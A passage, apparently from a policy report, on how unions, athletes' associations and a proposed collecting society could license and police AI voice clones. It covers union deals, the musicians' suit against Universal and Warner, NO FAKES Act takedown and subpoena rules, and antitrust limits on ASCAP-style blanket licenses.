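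According to the guide, whoever buys a bankrupt company's assets takes on the obligations that come with its replicas and would need the performer's consent for any new use. However, the union could not guarantee that the bankrupt company would pay what it already owed.

Under the 2026 film agreement, a studio that sells a replica stays responsible for what the buyer does with it unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the contract's protections in writing. If a studio breaks its promises on fully synthetic performers, the union can seek damages that exceed what a human would have earned. A studio would risk little by breaking those promises if the worst outcome were paying the normal fee late.

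A union may object to a voice clone even when the owner of the voice has agreed to it. In May 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to *Fortnite*, using an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice with his estate's approval. SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board against an Epic subsidiary, arguing that the company had replaced actors' work without giving the union notice and a chance to bargain. The union was also defending the jobs of people who imitate that voice for a living. A collecting society would face the same conflict between licensing a voice and protecting jobs whenever one member's clone took work from another.

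Unions also have trouble monitoring use, even when they have a signed contract and a list of employers. SAG-AFTRA and the advertisers, for example, agreed to seek a grant to develop an automated system for tracking commercials.

### Deals with voice companies

SAG-AFTRA has also made agreements with companies that clone voices. The first, with Replica Studios in January 2024, set terms for replicas in video games. Several well-known game actors said publicly that they had known nothing about it, although no member had to take part.

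The union's August 2024 agreement with Narrativ, an online marketplace for audio advertising, is closer to what a collecting society might offer. The union supplies the standard terms, and Narrativ finds the customers. Members can list a replica and set their own price, at or above the union's minimum for audio commercials. An advertiser needs the performer's consent for each commercial, and the performer keeps control of the script.

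Another agreement, with Ethovox in October 2024, concerns training. Ethovox planned to build a general voice model from recordings of consenting voice actors, and to pay them a session fee and then a share of the revenue for as long as the model was in use. This answers the objection that nobody can pay millions of speakers, because Ethovox would use far fewer. The model would still have to compete with free ones such as Qwen3-TTS.

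These agreements can't create demand, so a performer earns nothing from Narrativ until an advertiser pays union rates for a clone. A SAG-AFTRA rule also forbids members to consent to replicas in work that no union contract covers. The rule stops members from undercutting one another, but it shuts a little-known narrator out of the market for $5 clips, where a clone might have earned her something extra.

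### Equity in the United Kingdom

Equity, the British performers' union, also wants explicit consent and payment before anyone clones a performer or trains AI on their work. It has campaigned since 2022 under the slogan "Stop AI Stealing the Show", and it publishes template contract clauses for members. British law gives performers no general right in their voices, so Equity relies more than SAG-AFTRA does on contracts and data protection law.

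The limits of that approach became clear in 2025, when the Scottish voice actor Gayanne Potter discovered that ScotRail's new automated announcements used a synthetic voice built from her recordings. She had made them in 2021 for the speech company ReadSpeaker and said she had never agreed to this use. Equity supported her, but the dispute depended on an old contract that the union hadn't negotiated.

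Equity has also tried to get information collectively. In 2025 it threatened to organize mass subject access requests, in which people use data protection law to ask what personal data a company holds about them. A company can easily handle one request, but thousands at once would be expensive. Unlike a grievance, a request doesn't depend on the company having signed anything.

For film and television, the union has been seeking AI terms from Pact, the trade association for independent producers. In December 2025 it asked members working under its agreements with Pact whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to get adequate protection. Turnout was about 75 percent, and about 99 percent of voters said yes. The ballot was indicative, so members would have needed another vote before they could refuse with legal protection, but it showed producers that a standoff was possible.

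People without an agreement to rely on can still apply public pressure. *UK Agents Condemn AI Clauses in Contracts for Child Voice Actors* (Knapp, 2026) reports that more than 900 people in the UK signed an open letter from the Agents of Young Performers Association in June 2026, after a major studio refused to remove an AI clause from the contracts of children who voice an animated series. Such a letter may embarrass a studio into changing its contracts, but it isn't binding.

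### How athletes sell a group license

Unlike most unions, athletes' associations license their members' identities directly. An American football player who joins the NFL Players Association normally signs a group licensing authorization. This gives the association the right to license his name, picture, likeness and voice for products that use six or more players. He keeps the right to make his own endorsement deals.

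The association sells these rights as a group license to companies such as Electronic Arts, which makes the *Madden NFL* games. Since 2019 it has done so through OneTeam Partners, a company it founded with the baseball players' association and an investment firm. The game maker needs a separate license from the league for team names and uniforms. Players generally share the video game money equally, while those whose names sell more jerseys and similar products earn more from them.

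Group licensing saves a lot of negotiation. A football video game with 32 teams of 53 players needs licenses from 1,696 people. If each negotiation took $200 worth of the parties' time, separate deals would cost about $339,000 before any player was paid, and the game maker would have to negotiate many new ones every season as players came and went.

A group license also suits a roster because no single player is essential. In 2003 the baseball star Barry Bonds left his association's licensing program to make his own deals, and Electronic Arts released its baseball game with an invented slugger called Jon Dowd in his place. A company that wants one famous singer's voice can't substitute an invented singer.

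The players also know what they are agreeing to. A football player's replica plays football, and hardly anyone will think he endorses the touchdown. A narrator who signed once for every use would be conceding much more:

| | Football roster | 500 narrators in an app | One famous singer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer wants | Nearly everyone | A good selection | That singer |
| What happens if one person refuses | The game uses an invented player | The app offers another voice | There is no deal |
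| What the replica does | Plays football | Reads scripts not yet written | Sings what customers choose |
| Simplest way to divide the fee | Equally | By use | The singer keeps it |

Narrators are enough like a roster of athletes that a group license is worth trying, provided that it limits which scripts the cloned voices can read. The athletes' rule about six or more people would also be useful, because a society could then license any product with at least six voices, while a customer who wanted one particular narrator would have to negotiate with her directly.

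### The retired players' suit

More than 2,000 retired NFL players signed authorizations that promised them a share of the money from licensing retired players as a group, but they received nothing under those forms. Bernard Parrish, a former defensive back, sued the players' association and its licensing company in 2007, and the Hall of Fame cornerback Herb Adderley later represented the class at trial.

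*Madden* included famous teams from the past, but retired players on those teams who had no separate deal received no fee. Evidence at the trial showed that an executive at the licensing company had told Electronic Arts to make those players unrecognizable.

In November 2008 a federal jury in San Francisco found that the association had breached its duty to the retired players. It awarded them $28.1 million, made up of $7.1 million in compensation and $21 million in punitive damages. The association settled the following year for $26.25 million, or about $12,700 for each of the 2,062 players before legal fees.

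The retired players had given permission without getting a clear right to any particular pool of money. A society for voices could easily repeat this mistake if it signed up thousands of little-known narrators to make its catalog look large, then put most of its effort into selling the popular ones. Its membership form should state which licenses each narrator is joining, how the society will divide the money, and what she gets if nobody chooses her voice.

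### The offer to college players

College football players have no union to bargain for them, so Electronic Arts made each of them the same offer. The company had depicted real players in its earlier college games without paying them. After former players sued, the company and a licensing firm agreed to pay $40 million, and the series stopped in 2013.

For *College Football 25*, its July 2024 return to college football games, EA Sports offered each player $600 and a copy of the game. More than 10,000 accepted. The game had 134 teams of up to 85 players, or about 11,400 places, so players who opted in filled roughly 88 percent or more of them. Arch Manning, a famous Texas quarterback, declined at first but later joined.

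An opt-in can therefore reach nearly everyone under the right conditions. The colleges had a list of every player and a way to contact them, the form covered one simple use, and most players badly wanted to be in the game. Professional narrators come closest to meeting these conditions among the people a society for voices might enroll.

High take-up doesn't show that the price was fair, because each player could only accept $600 or stay out, and one player staying out would have cost the company almost nothing. The College Football Players Association, an advocacy group, had called for a boycott over an earlier proposal of about $500. At $600 each, 10,000 players cost the company about $6 million. The base payment rose to $1,500 for the next year's game, which suggests the company could have afforded more the first time.

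### The musicians' suit against the labels

The American Federation of Musicians, a union for instrumentalists in the United States and Canada, sued Universal and Warner on June 5, 2026, seeking a share of the money from Universal's deal with Udio and Warner's deals with Udio and Suno. The union claims that the labels had paid nothing to the session musicians who played on the licensed recordings. It wants damages and an order making the labels disclose which recordings the AI companies used, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Musicians' union sues UMG and Warner Music* (2026).

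The case depends on a "new use" clause in the union's contract with the labels. According to Complete Music Update's *AFM insists 'new use' clause in its musicians agreement applies to AI* (2026), a label that uses a recording in a way the contract doesn't cover must pay the musicians as if it had called them back to record for that purpose. The rate comes from whichever other union agreement covers that kind of session, such as the film agreement when a song is used in a film.

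No union agreement sets a rate for AI training. Warner argues that the clause therefore "has nothing to point to" and that the company owes nothing. Universal says the clause is a way of converting rates, not an open-ended right to royalties, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner* (2026).

The union replies that the clause was part of a 1999 bargain in which labels gained the freedom to reuse recordings for purposes nobody had thought of, and in return agreed to pay for that reuse. The union adds that music made by these AI systems may later appear on streaming services or in videos, uses for which rates already exist.

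The labels have a real argument, because the clause takes its rates from elsewhere and can't set a payment where no rate exists. But on their reading, musicians would get no payment for the newest uses, which seems odd for a clause about new uses. The labels also have to answer the union's claim, in its amended complaint, that the clause requires them not only to pay but also to notify it of such licenses, which a label can do without knowing the rate (American Federation of Musicians, 2026).

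In August, Universal and the two Warner labels in the case asked Judge Edgardo Ramos to dismiss it. He was still considering their motions in mid-September, according to Houghton (2026), in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians' union lawsuit* (2026) reports that he has put the exchange of evidence on hold until he rules, so the labels don't have to hand over their AI contracts before then.

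The two sides are also negotiating their next contract and have exchanged proposals on AI pay. Warner accused the union of using the lawsuit to gain an advantage in those talks. In October, before the talks were due to resume on November 3, the union launched a public campaign called "Human Made, Human Paid". *AFM launches 'Human Made, Human Paid' AI Music Campaign* (Houghton, 2026) lists its demands as consent, credit and compensation whenever labels license recordings to AI companies. The demand for consent covers both AI training and clones of a musician's voice or playing.

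The artists' rights blog The Trichordist supports the campaign with a separate legal argument. A label may own a recording without owning the performer's right of publicity, so "a copyright license is not a license of personal identity" (*Human Made, Human Paid*, 2026). This argument is strongest for a singer whose voice listeners can recognize, and weaker for a session violinist, whom few people could identify from her playing.

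Given the labels' defense, a collecting society that writes a promise of payment for future uses into its contracts should include a default rate, or at least a procedure for setting one, such as arbitration within six months. Otherwise customers can cite each new technology as a reason not to pay.

### People the agreements leave out

Companies sign union contracts because they want union labor. A small business that makes advertisements with a free voice cloner doesn't need union labor, so the threat of a strike gives it no reason to sign. Unions can legally bargain jointly over employees' pay, and the NO FAKES Act would exempt their agreements from its licensing rules, but neither the bargaining right nor the exemption would require a company to sign a contract.

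The contracts also cover only particular jobs. A SAG-AFTRA actor has strong protection when she records a commercial for a company that has signed the Commercials Contracts. If someone clones her voice from a podcast she made at home, those contracts don't apply, and she has to rely on state law like anybody else.

Many working performers are outside the system. In *We Need a Union*, a petition to the American Federation of Musicians, Ray complains that past negotiations have excluded independent musicians and calls on the union to fight for them in its talks with the labels. A musician who records at home and sells through a distributor has no major label to bargain with. A collecting society could be more useful to her than a union, because it licenses customers and doesn't require her to have an employer.

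Amateurs and private individuals have even less to bargain with. A nurse whose voice was cloned from a voicemail can't go on strike against whoever cloned it, and nobody will pay $600 to put her in a video game. She probably wants the clone taken down rather than a royalty, and for that she needs a law that covers people who never signed an agreement.

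## Enforcement against people and services without a license

Songwriters' societies have dealt for a century with businesses that refuse to sign a license. They start with letters and phone calls, then sue a small number of those who still refuse. This works well against bars and radio stations, which are easy to find and can usually pay. A society for voices would face some unlicensed users like these and others it could never find.

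### How societies pursue bars and stations

BoatYard Lake Norman, a waterfront venue in North Carolina, is a typical target. According to a complaint described in *Swizz Beatz Sues North Carolina Nightspot Over Alleged DMX Copyright Violations* (Williams, 2026), ASCAP called, emailed and wrote to the venue for years to offer a license, and the venue kept declining. In June 2026 the producer Swizz Beatz, who co-wrote one of the songs the venue allegedly played, sued it together with several publishers. ASCAP members filed about a dozen such suits around the country that week.

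Societies often gather evidence for these cases by sending someone to the bar for an evening to write down the songs. US copyright law lets a court award $750 to $30,000 for each song, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, so four songs can easily cost a bar more than years of license fees. Hundreds of thousands of businesses play music, so a dozen suits work mainly by deterring the businesses that aren't sued.

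Holdouts are rarer in radio. *Four Radio Groups Face ASCAP Suits Over Unlicensed Music* (Coats, 2026) reports that ASCAP sued four groups with a total of 15 stations, while its settlement with commercial radio covers almost 10,000 stations. Music Business Worldwide's *ASCAP sues four radio groups* describes the four as small broadcasters in South Dakota, Indiana, Mississippi and New Hampshire. Societies also sue former customers. Music Business Worldwide's *Global Music Rights sues Music Choice, alleging ‘willful’ copyright infringement* describes a suit over 95 songs that a music-programming company allegedly kept using after its license expired.

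Swizz Beatz and the publishers are the plaintiffs in the BoatYard case, not ASCAP, because US copyright law lets only the owner of an exclusive right sue, and ASCAP's members give it a non-exclusive license. A society for voices could likewise organize lawsuits that its members bring.

### Four kinds of cloner

The people who clone voices without a license differ much more than bars do:

| Cloner | Can the society find them? | Can it stop them? | Can it charge them? |
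|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloning service | Yes | Sometimes | If the service wants a license or loses in court |
| Advertiser | Usually | Yes | Often |
| Anonymous uploader | Only through the platform | One recording at a time | Rarely |
| Scammer with free software | Rarely | No | No |

A commercial service has a company name and a website, and anyone can test it by buying a clip, but it may not have much money. Lovo had only about $245,000 in assets when it filed for bankruptcy, so the voice actors might have collected little money even if they had won completely.

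Among those who use cloned voices without a license, advertisers are the most like bars that play music without one. An advertiser has to put its brand in the advertisement, and it usually has more to lose than the license would have cost. A national campaign is also likely to reach someone who recognizes the voice, though a narrator may never hear an advertisement that runs only in another state.

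Enforcement against an anonymous uploader is harder because the society has to go through a platform to remove the recording or learn who posted it. The name may be false or belong to a teenager with no money. Even when the society wins, it will often spend more on legal work than it collects.

Pursuing scammers is a job for the police and regulators. After the fake Biden robocall of January 2024, the Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind it, $6 million, and a phone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. The commission could trace the calls through phone companies, which a collecting society can't do. Kramer said he wouldn't pay the fine. Since even a government agency has trouble collecting from someone it has identified, a society has little hope of collecting from an anonymous scammer who runs Qwen3-TTS on a laptop.

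### Safeguards at cloning services

Cloning services could prevent some of these cases by checking that the speaker has consented. In March 2025 the nonprofit Consumer Reports published an assessment of six services. On four of them (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo), its researchers could clone a voice from publicly available audio after ticking a box to confirm that they had the right to do so. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, had technical steps that made it harder to clone someone else's voice.

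A ticked consent box gives a company evidence to cite in court, but it doesn't stop anyone from cloning a voice without permission. Better checks, such as Alania-2's live reading of a random sentence, cost very little. The obstacle is that a service that adds a minute of checking may lose customers to one that doesn't.

Services do respond to pressure from organized performers. In October 2025, OpenAI's video app Sora 2 generated clips with the actor Bryan Cranston's voice and face without his consent. Cranston took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, and that month OpenAI announced stronger safeguards in a joint statement with him, the union and talent agencies. An unknown narrator complaining alone would probably not have got a joint statement. A society could complain for her, run its own version of the Consumer Reports test every year, and refuse to license its members' voices to services that failed.

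People who run open models at home would still escape these checks, but many customers want something that works in a browser, and they won't install software to save a few dollars.

### Notices and subpoenas

If a safeguard fails, the society needs to get the recording taken down. Platforms have their own takedown rules, but the NO FAKES Act, which the U.S. Congress hasn't passed, would give everyone a federal procedure. The details here come from the committee's version of the Senate bill.

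The procedure starts with a written notice to the platform. The person whose voice was cloned or anyone authorized to act for them can sign it, which would include a collecting society with the member's permission. The notice must identify the person, give the location of the material, and include a statement that the signer believes in good faith that the use is unauthorized and that none of the bill's exceptions applies. An agent must also swear, under penalty of perjury, that it has authority to act.

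A society could also ask for a subpoena to identify the uploader. It would file the notice with the clerk of any federal district court, along with a draft subpoena and a sworn statement that it will use the name only to protect rights under the bill. If the papers are in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena. The platform then has to hand over whatever identifying information it has, which may be only an email address.

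These two powers would make a society useful to members who never earn license fees. A narrator could join, give it a recording of her voice and leave the paperwork to its staff.

### What platforms would have to remove

A platform that receives a valid notice would have to remove the recording "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". If it did so and followed the other rules, it would owe nothing.

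Sites that mainly host users' uploads, such as YouTube, would also have to remove later uploads that match the recording's digital fingerprint, which the bill defines as an identifier unique to one piece of material. The match must be so precise that a mistake is effectively impossible. Search engines, app stores and web hosts that sign up to the system would only have to remove the item or link in the notice.

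The matching rule applies only to new copies of the same clip, uploaded after the site has processed a notice. Suppose someone posts a clone of Anna's voice praising a diet pill. The society sends a notice, and the site removes the clip and blocks new copies. If the uploader changes one word and generates the speech again, the new clip is different material with a different fingerprint, so the society has to send another notice. It also has to send separate notices for copies that were on the site before the site processed the first notice.

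The platform also chooses the fingerprinting method. The bill's example is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's exact contents. Cutting half a second from the end of the clip changes the hash completely, so a platform that used only hashes would miss the shortened version. Content ID's audio fingerprints would probably catch it, but the bill doesn't require a method that can.

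Beyond this matching, platforms would have no duty to monitor their sites for clones. The society or its members would have to find each new clip, which is the expensive part of enforcement. A site could host 10,000 different clones of Anna and stay within the law as long as it removed each one when told.

### Disputed removals

An uploader who thinks the platform made a mistake could send a counter-notice. They would have to sign it by hand in front of a notary, explain why the recording is lawful and agree that they can be sued in a US federal court. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, says the recording would go back up if nobody sues within 14 days, but the committee's text lets the platform choose whether to restore it.

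The society's authority as an agent may end at this point, because only an "eligible plaintiff" can keep the recording down by suing. Eligible plaintiffs are the right holder, the parent or guardian of a child, or, for a recording artist, a company (usually a label) with an exclusive contract for the artist's services or recordings.

| Step | Society acting only as an agent | Society that counts as a right holder |
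|---|---|---|
| Send a removal notice | Yes | Yes |
| Ask for a subpoena | Yes | Yes |
| Sue to keep a disputed recording down | No | Yes |
| Sue for damages | No | Yes |

If a society's licenses from its members made it a right holder, it could sue in its own name, which ASCAP can't do for its members' songs. The bill's signature rules for living adults make it uncertain whether the licenses would do that, so it would be safer for each member to agree in advance to act as the plaintiff when necessary, with the society paying the lawyer.

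Labels would have a clearer right to sue than societies would. If a singer likes a fan's clone of her voice and takes no action, her label could still sue the fan. She could prevent that by giving the fan a signed license, unless her contract with the label forbids it.

### Damages and who would escape them

The plaintiff would get the larger of two amounts, the actual losses plus the cloner's profits, or a sum set by the bill:

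| Who made the clone public | Sum set by the bill |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that isn't an online platform | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that tried in good faith to follow the rules | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that didn't | $5,000 per copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work |

A court would also make a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's legal fees, and could add punitive damages for malice or fraud. Labeling a recording as AI-generated would not be a defense.

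These sums would give an advertiser a good reason to buy a license. If skipping a license saves $3,000 and losing a lawsuit costs $25,000, skipping it loses money on average once the chance of losing a lawsuit passes 12 percent. For a $5 clip, the threshold would be 0.02 percent. Including legal fees lowers these thresholds.

But the advertiser is liable only if it knows, or deliberately avoids learning, that the clone is unauthorized. A small business that bought a voice from Lovo could reasonably have believed that Lovo had permission to sell it. A letter from a society would give the business that knowledge, but if it then took the advertisement down promptly, it would owe nothing, even for the months the advertisement had already run. So the bill would help a society much more with stopping uses than with collecting money for past ones.

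A rule the committee added creates another problem for little-known members. It protects someone who publishes a clone with a "purely coincidental" resemblance to a person who isn't publicly recognized or whose voice has no commercial value. The rule is sensible, since an invented voice can easily sound like somebody. But a dishonest advertiser who cloned an obscure narrator could claim the resemblance was coincidental, a defense the rule wouldn't allow against a film star. The best reply would be evidence of how the advertiser made the voice, such as the reference recording, and a lawsuit may be the only way to get it.

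The rule on damages covers only clones made available to the public. That probably includes a robocall to thousands of voters but not a single call to a victim's bank. This gap is less serious because other laws already punish fraud, but it leaves a collecting society with no role in the most frightening cases.

### Why most cloning tools escape

A company that supplies cloning software would be liable for what its customers publish only if the software is primarily designed to make unauthorized replicas of specifically identified people, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose.

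ElevenLabs and Qwen3-TTS would almost certainly escape, because they can clone anyone, including the customer, and have many lawful uses. A website that offers a ready-made copy of one singer's voice is much less likely to escape. In 2024 the BPI, which represents British record labels, threatened to sue Jammable, a site where users could pick models of famous singers. Lovo's "Kyle Snow" is harder to classify. If the actors are right, Lovo built it to sound like one real man, but the company didn't identify him to customers.

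Damages for an illegal tool range from $5,000 per product for an individual to $750,000 per product for a platform that made no good-faith effort. These damages could close a site with a thousand unauthorized celebrity voices. But they don't let a society force a general cloning service to buy a license, so the society would have to offer something the service wants.

FIRE, an American free-speech group, objected that the phrase "primarily designed" in an earlier version of the bill is too vague and could catch open-source developers whose models sometimes happen to sound like a real person. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that the bill could catch a tool that animates old photographs without approval from everyone in them. Both kinds of tool look fairly safe under the committee's text, because neither is aimed at a specifically identified person. But someone could argue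 that the customer identifies the person by uploading a photo or a recording, and a small developer might not be able to afford to litigate the question.

### The risk to lawful speech

The exceptions cover news, sports broadcasts, documentaries, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses. A documentary is not exempt if the clone gives the false impression that the real person took part. None of the exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

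The Cato Institute objects that this is a closed list, with conditions such as "bona fide" that the First Amendment doesn't contain. Its best example comes from the committee's debate, where Senator Peter Welch defended the bill by citing an AI advertisement that attacked a Vermont congresswoman and "was not satire". A deceptive political advertisement may be nasty, but political speech gets the strongest constitutional protection. A society that sent notices for politicians would soon be deciding what counts as fair criticism of them.

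Platforms would have strong reasons to remove anything that draws a complaint. Suppose a site is 99 percent sure that a clip is parody. Leaving it up carries a 1 percent chance of owing $25,000, or $250 on average, and the clip may earn the site only a few cents. The bill limits damages for a platform that reasonably believes a recording isn't a replica, but not for one that reasonably mistakes an unlawful replica for parody. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, argues that the jump from $25,000 to $750,000 increases the pressure to remove clips.

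Many notices could be mistaken. The Cato Institute cites studies of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law behind most copyright takedowns, that found 5 to 70 percent of notices were false or improper. The range is wide partly because the studies count different things. At those rates, a society that sent 50,000 notices a year would send between 2,500 and 35,000 false or improper ones.

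The bill would punish a knowingly false notice with $25,000 or the actual damages and legal fees, whichever is greater. A sender who failed to consider in good faith whether an exception applies would be treated as knowing the notice was false. A society that let its speaker-matching software send notices automatically would therefore run a serious risk of penalties, because such software often picks the wrong person. Having a person check every match, at $2 per review, would cost little compared with the penalty. However, the penalty applies only if somebody sues, and most people whose joke videos are taken down won't.

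The 2026 bill added counter-notices partly to answer such complaints. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, presents them as a protection for free speech. But having to visit a notary to file one is a heavy burden for someone who posted a 20-second impression. *Tell Congress* (2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still calls for rejecting the bill as another layer of censorship on top of existing takedown systems.

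Subpoenas are the more serious worry. As EFF pointed out about an earlier version, a court clerk issues them, not a judge, and the applicant doesn't have to prove anything. A company could use one to find out which employee made a parody of its chief executive, and the employee might lose their job even if the company never sued. A judge ought to consider first whether an exception applies. Until the law requires that, a society could make it a rule to seek a name only when a member is ready to sue and an outside lawyer has checked the case.

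### What compliance would cost platforms

*The Real Costs of the NO FAKES Act* (2025), from CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, estimates that compliance would cost a start-up whose users upload a million files a month $1.64 million in the first year. That total consists of $500,000 to fingerprint 10 million existing files, $600,000 to fingerprint new ones and $540,000 to process 5,000 notices a month at $9 each.

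The estimate is for the 2025 bill, and its fingerprinting costs look too high for the committee's version. A site would have to match only files uploaded after a notice, so it wouldn't need to fingerprint its old catalog. It could also use a simple hash, which costs almost nothing, instead of paying a vendor five cents a file. CCIA also assumes, without giving evidence, that one upload in 200 would draw a notice. The rate could be far lower on a site for holiday photos or higher on one for celebrity clips.

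Handling notices would still be a significant expense for small sites. A society could reduce it by sending notices in a standard format with the evidence attached, but it could also greatly increase it by sending them in bulk, which an individual can't do.

### Why individuals need help

The argument for letting a society act is that hardly anyone can police their own voice. A narrator who searched each of 20 sites for ten minutes a day would spend more than 1,200 hours a year and still miss clips that didn't mention her name. A society can run one search for all its members.

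Delay can also cause most of the harm. In January 2024 a recording spread online in which the principal of a high school near Baltimore appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He received threats and went on leave. Police concluded that the recording was an AI fake and charged the school's athletic director that April. A quick removal would have helped the principal more than any royalty. But he wasn't a performer and would have had no reason to join a society beforehand. To protect people like him, a society would have to accept them as members on the day they needed help, probably without charging them.

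The speech objections seem strongest against automatic notices and easy subpoenas, and fairly weak against collective representation itself. A society deals with the same platforms every week, so bad notices would damage its reputation with them, while an angry individual may send only one notice. Paying the society's staff by the number of removals would be a mistake.

### Taking the revenue instead

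Most music owners who use Content ID on YouTube take a video's advertising revenue instead of having the video removed. The NO FAKES Act's notice system doesn't offer that choice. A platform and a collecting society would have to add it by contract, and the person whose voice was cloned would have to allow the use.

Suppose a fan's song with a cloned voice gets a million views and earns $2,000 in advertising. If the singer has it removed, she gets nothing and the fan is annoyed. If she leaves it up in exchange for half the revenue, she gets $1,000, and the owner of the song can share the rest with the fan. She also doesn't have to find and remove every new copy, because copies earn her money too.

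Claiming revenue makes sense for a love song but not for a fake endorsement of a politician, where payment would make things worse because the member would profit from the lie. The society could use the existing consent record to decide, asking for removal of anything a member has prohibited and claiming revenue only where she has chosen "allowed with terms".

Revenue claims also invite a different kind of abuse from removal notices, because a false claim earns the claimant money rather than just a removal, and the uploader may not notice for months. A society that collected revenue on a mistaken match would take money from an innocent singer and give it to one of its own members. It should have a person confirm the voice before claiming revenue, and repay the uploader with interest if the claim is wrong.

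Most clips will earn little or no revenue to share. A recording with 300 views earns less than a dollar, and many sites pay uploaders nothing. In these cases, the member can have the clip removed or ignore it, and ignoring it will often be sensible if the clip is harmless and few people will hear it.

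## Antitrust objections and safeguards

A collecting society sets one price for people who would otherwise compete with each other, and in most markets that is illegal. If ten plumbers agree to charge at least $150 an hour, an American court will find the agreement illegal without asking whether $150 is fair. A society that set the fee for 10,000 narrators' cloned voices could look much like that agreement. Songwriters' societies have survived this objection for more than 80 years, partly by accepting rules that would be hard to combine with a narrator's right to refuse.

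### Why the blanket license survived

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits. They skip this weighing for a few kinds of agreement that hardly ever have benefits, and treat them as illegal per se. Price-fixing among competitors is the best-known example.

CBS had bought blanket licenses for its television network from ASCAP and BMI since the late 1940s. It later sued both societies, arguing that songwriters who let a society set one fee for all their songs were fixing prices. A trial judge dismissed the case, an appeals court ruled that the licenses were illegal per se, and in 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to one.

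Justice Byron White conceded that the songwriters had literally fixed a price, but noted that two business partners do the same when they decide what to charge. He found that the arrangement did more than suppress competition. Most users wanted immediate access to any song, with protection from lawsuits, which no songwriter could offer alone. ASCAP was therefore selling a new product, with individual songs as its raw material, and that product needed a price. CBS could also have licensed songs directly from ASCAP's members, who had kept the right to sell them.

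The Court sent the case back for review under the rule of reason, without declaring blanket licenses legal in general. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented. He agreed that the licenses weren't illegal per se but thought they failed the rule of reason. In 1980 the appeals court upheld the licenses because CBS hadn't shown that direct licensing was impractical.

A society for voices could use White's argument to defend a license that gives a video app access to 500 narrators at once. The argument is much weaker if the society requires an audiobook publisher to pay at least $3,000 for any member's clone. The publisher wants only one voice and could buy it directly from the narrator, so the society does little except raise the price.

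White also wrote in a footnote that per-use licenses "might be even more susceptible to the per se rule" than blanket licenses. This is a problem for voice licensing, because a society that charges a standard fee per clip and lets each member approve each customer protects consent better than one that sells a bundle. A per-clip society could cite White's view that the appeals court's rule went too far if it also outlawed standard fees for categories of use, but its legal position would still be less certain than ASCAP's.

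White wrote in another footnote that if ASCAP stopped licensing and only policed the market and sued infringers, its members would hardly be breaking antitrust law. A voice society that keeps consent records, looks for clones and sends removal notices, but leaves prices to its members, should therefore face little antitrust risk.

### The consent decrees

The Justice Department sued ASCAP and BMI in 1941, and both settled under consent decrees, court-approved agreements that still govern them. *Statement of the Department of Justice* (Delrahim, 2021) summarizes many of the decrees' terms.

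Under its decree, ASCAP can take only non-exclusive rights from its members. ASCAP and BMI must license anyone who asks, and offer the same terms to similar customers. They must accept any songwriter who meets certain requirements, and can't hold members to contracts longer than five years. ASCAP must also offer broadcasters a per-program license, with a fee based on the revenue of the programs that use its music. It must price this license so that it is a genuine alternative to the blanket license.

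If ASCAP and a customer can't agree on a fee within 60 days, the customer can ask a federal court in New York to set a reasonable one. ASCAP then has to prove that its own figure is reasonable. BMI's decree has included a similar procedure since 1994. These "rate courts" try to estimate what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller in a competitive market, which is difficult because no such market exists. In 2014 one judge set the rate that Pandora, an internet radio company, owed ASCAP at 1.85 percent of revenue and refused to raise it to 3 percent. A year later another judge set Pandora's rate for BMI at 2.5 percent. The two judges had partly different evidence, but the societies are similar in size, so the gap suggests that a court's estimate can easily be off by a third.

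The decrees also need enforcement. In 2016 ASCAP paid $1.75 million to settle the Justice Department's claim that it had broken its decree, according to DisCo's *On Heels of DOJ Antitrust Contempt Action*. ASCAP had signed exclusive contracts with about 150 members, which blocked the direct deals that the Supreme Court had relied on.

The duty to license anyone who asks would cause the most trouble for voices. Some large music publishers wanted to keep ASCAP and BMI for radio but withdraw their songs from digital services, where they thought direct bargaining would earn them more. In 2013 the rate courts held that the decrees don't allow this "partial withdrawal". A narrator who permits product videos but prohibits political advertisements is also making a partial withdrawal, for reasons of conscience instead of price. ASCAP and BMI do let members exclude political campaigns, but a voice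 society would need such an exception for every sort of use.

### The 2021 review and after

The Justice Department has reviewed the decrees twice in recent years. It closed the first review without changing them (Department of Justice, 2016), and the second drew more than 800 written comments. Critics said that rules from the age of the phonograph made little sense for streaming. The economists Thomas Lenard and Lawrence White argued that ending the decrees would help competition, but they wanted a careful transition and better databases of who owns which song (Technology Policy Institute, *Lenard and White to DOJ*). ASCAP proposed a simpler decree that would eventually expire.

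Many ASCAP and BMI customers wanted to keep the decrees. Grunes and Stucke, in *Potential Legal Issues in Terminating the ASCAP and BMI Decrees*, credit the decrees with reducing the antitrust risk from the two societies while preserving the savings from collective licensing.

In January 2021 Makan Delrahim, then head of the department's antitrust division, closed the second review and left the decrees in place without endorsing them. In his statement he said that decrees lasting forever "are not the answer", favored market prices over compulsory licenses, and called for a new review every five years. The next review would have been due in 2026, but the department doesn't appear to have announced one. Most of the argument since 2021 has been about societies that have no decree.

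### When a joint price is lower

Licensees complain that new societies have made music more expensive. That seems odd, since more sellers usually mean lower prices, but a simple example explains how it can happen. Suppose that everyone buys a product at a price of 0, nobody buys it at a price of 1, and in between the share of customers who buy is

Q = 1 − P

Assume that supplying the product costs nothing, which is nearly true of a license.

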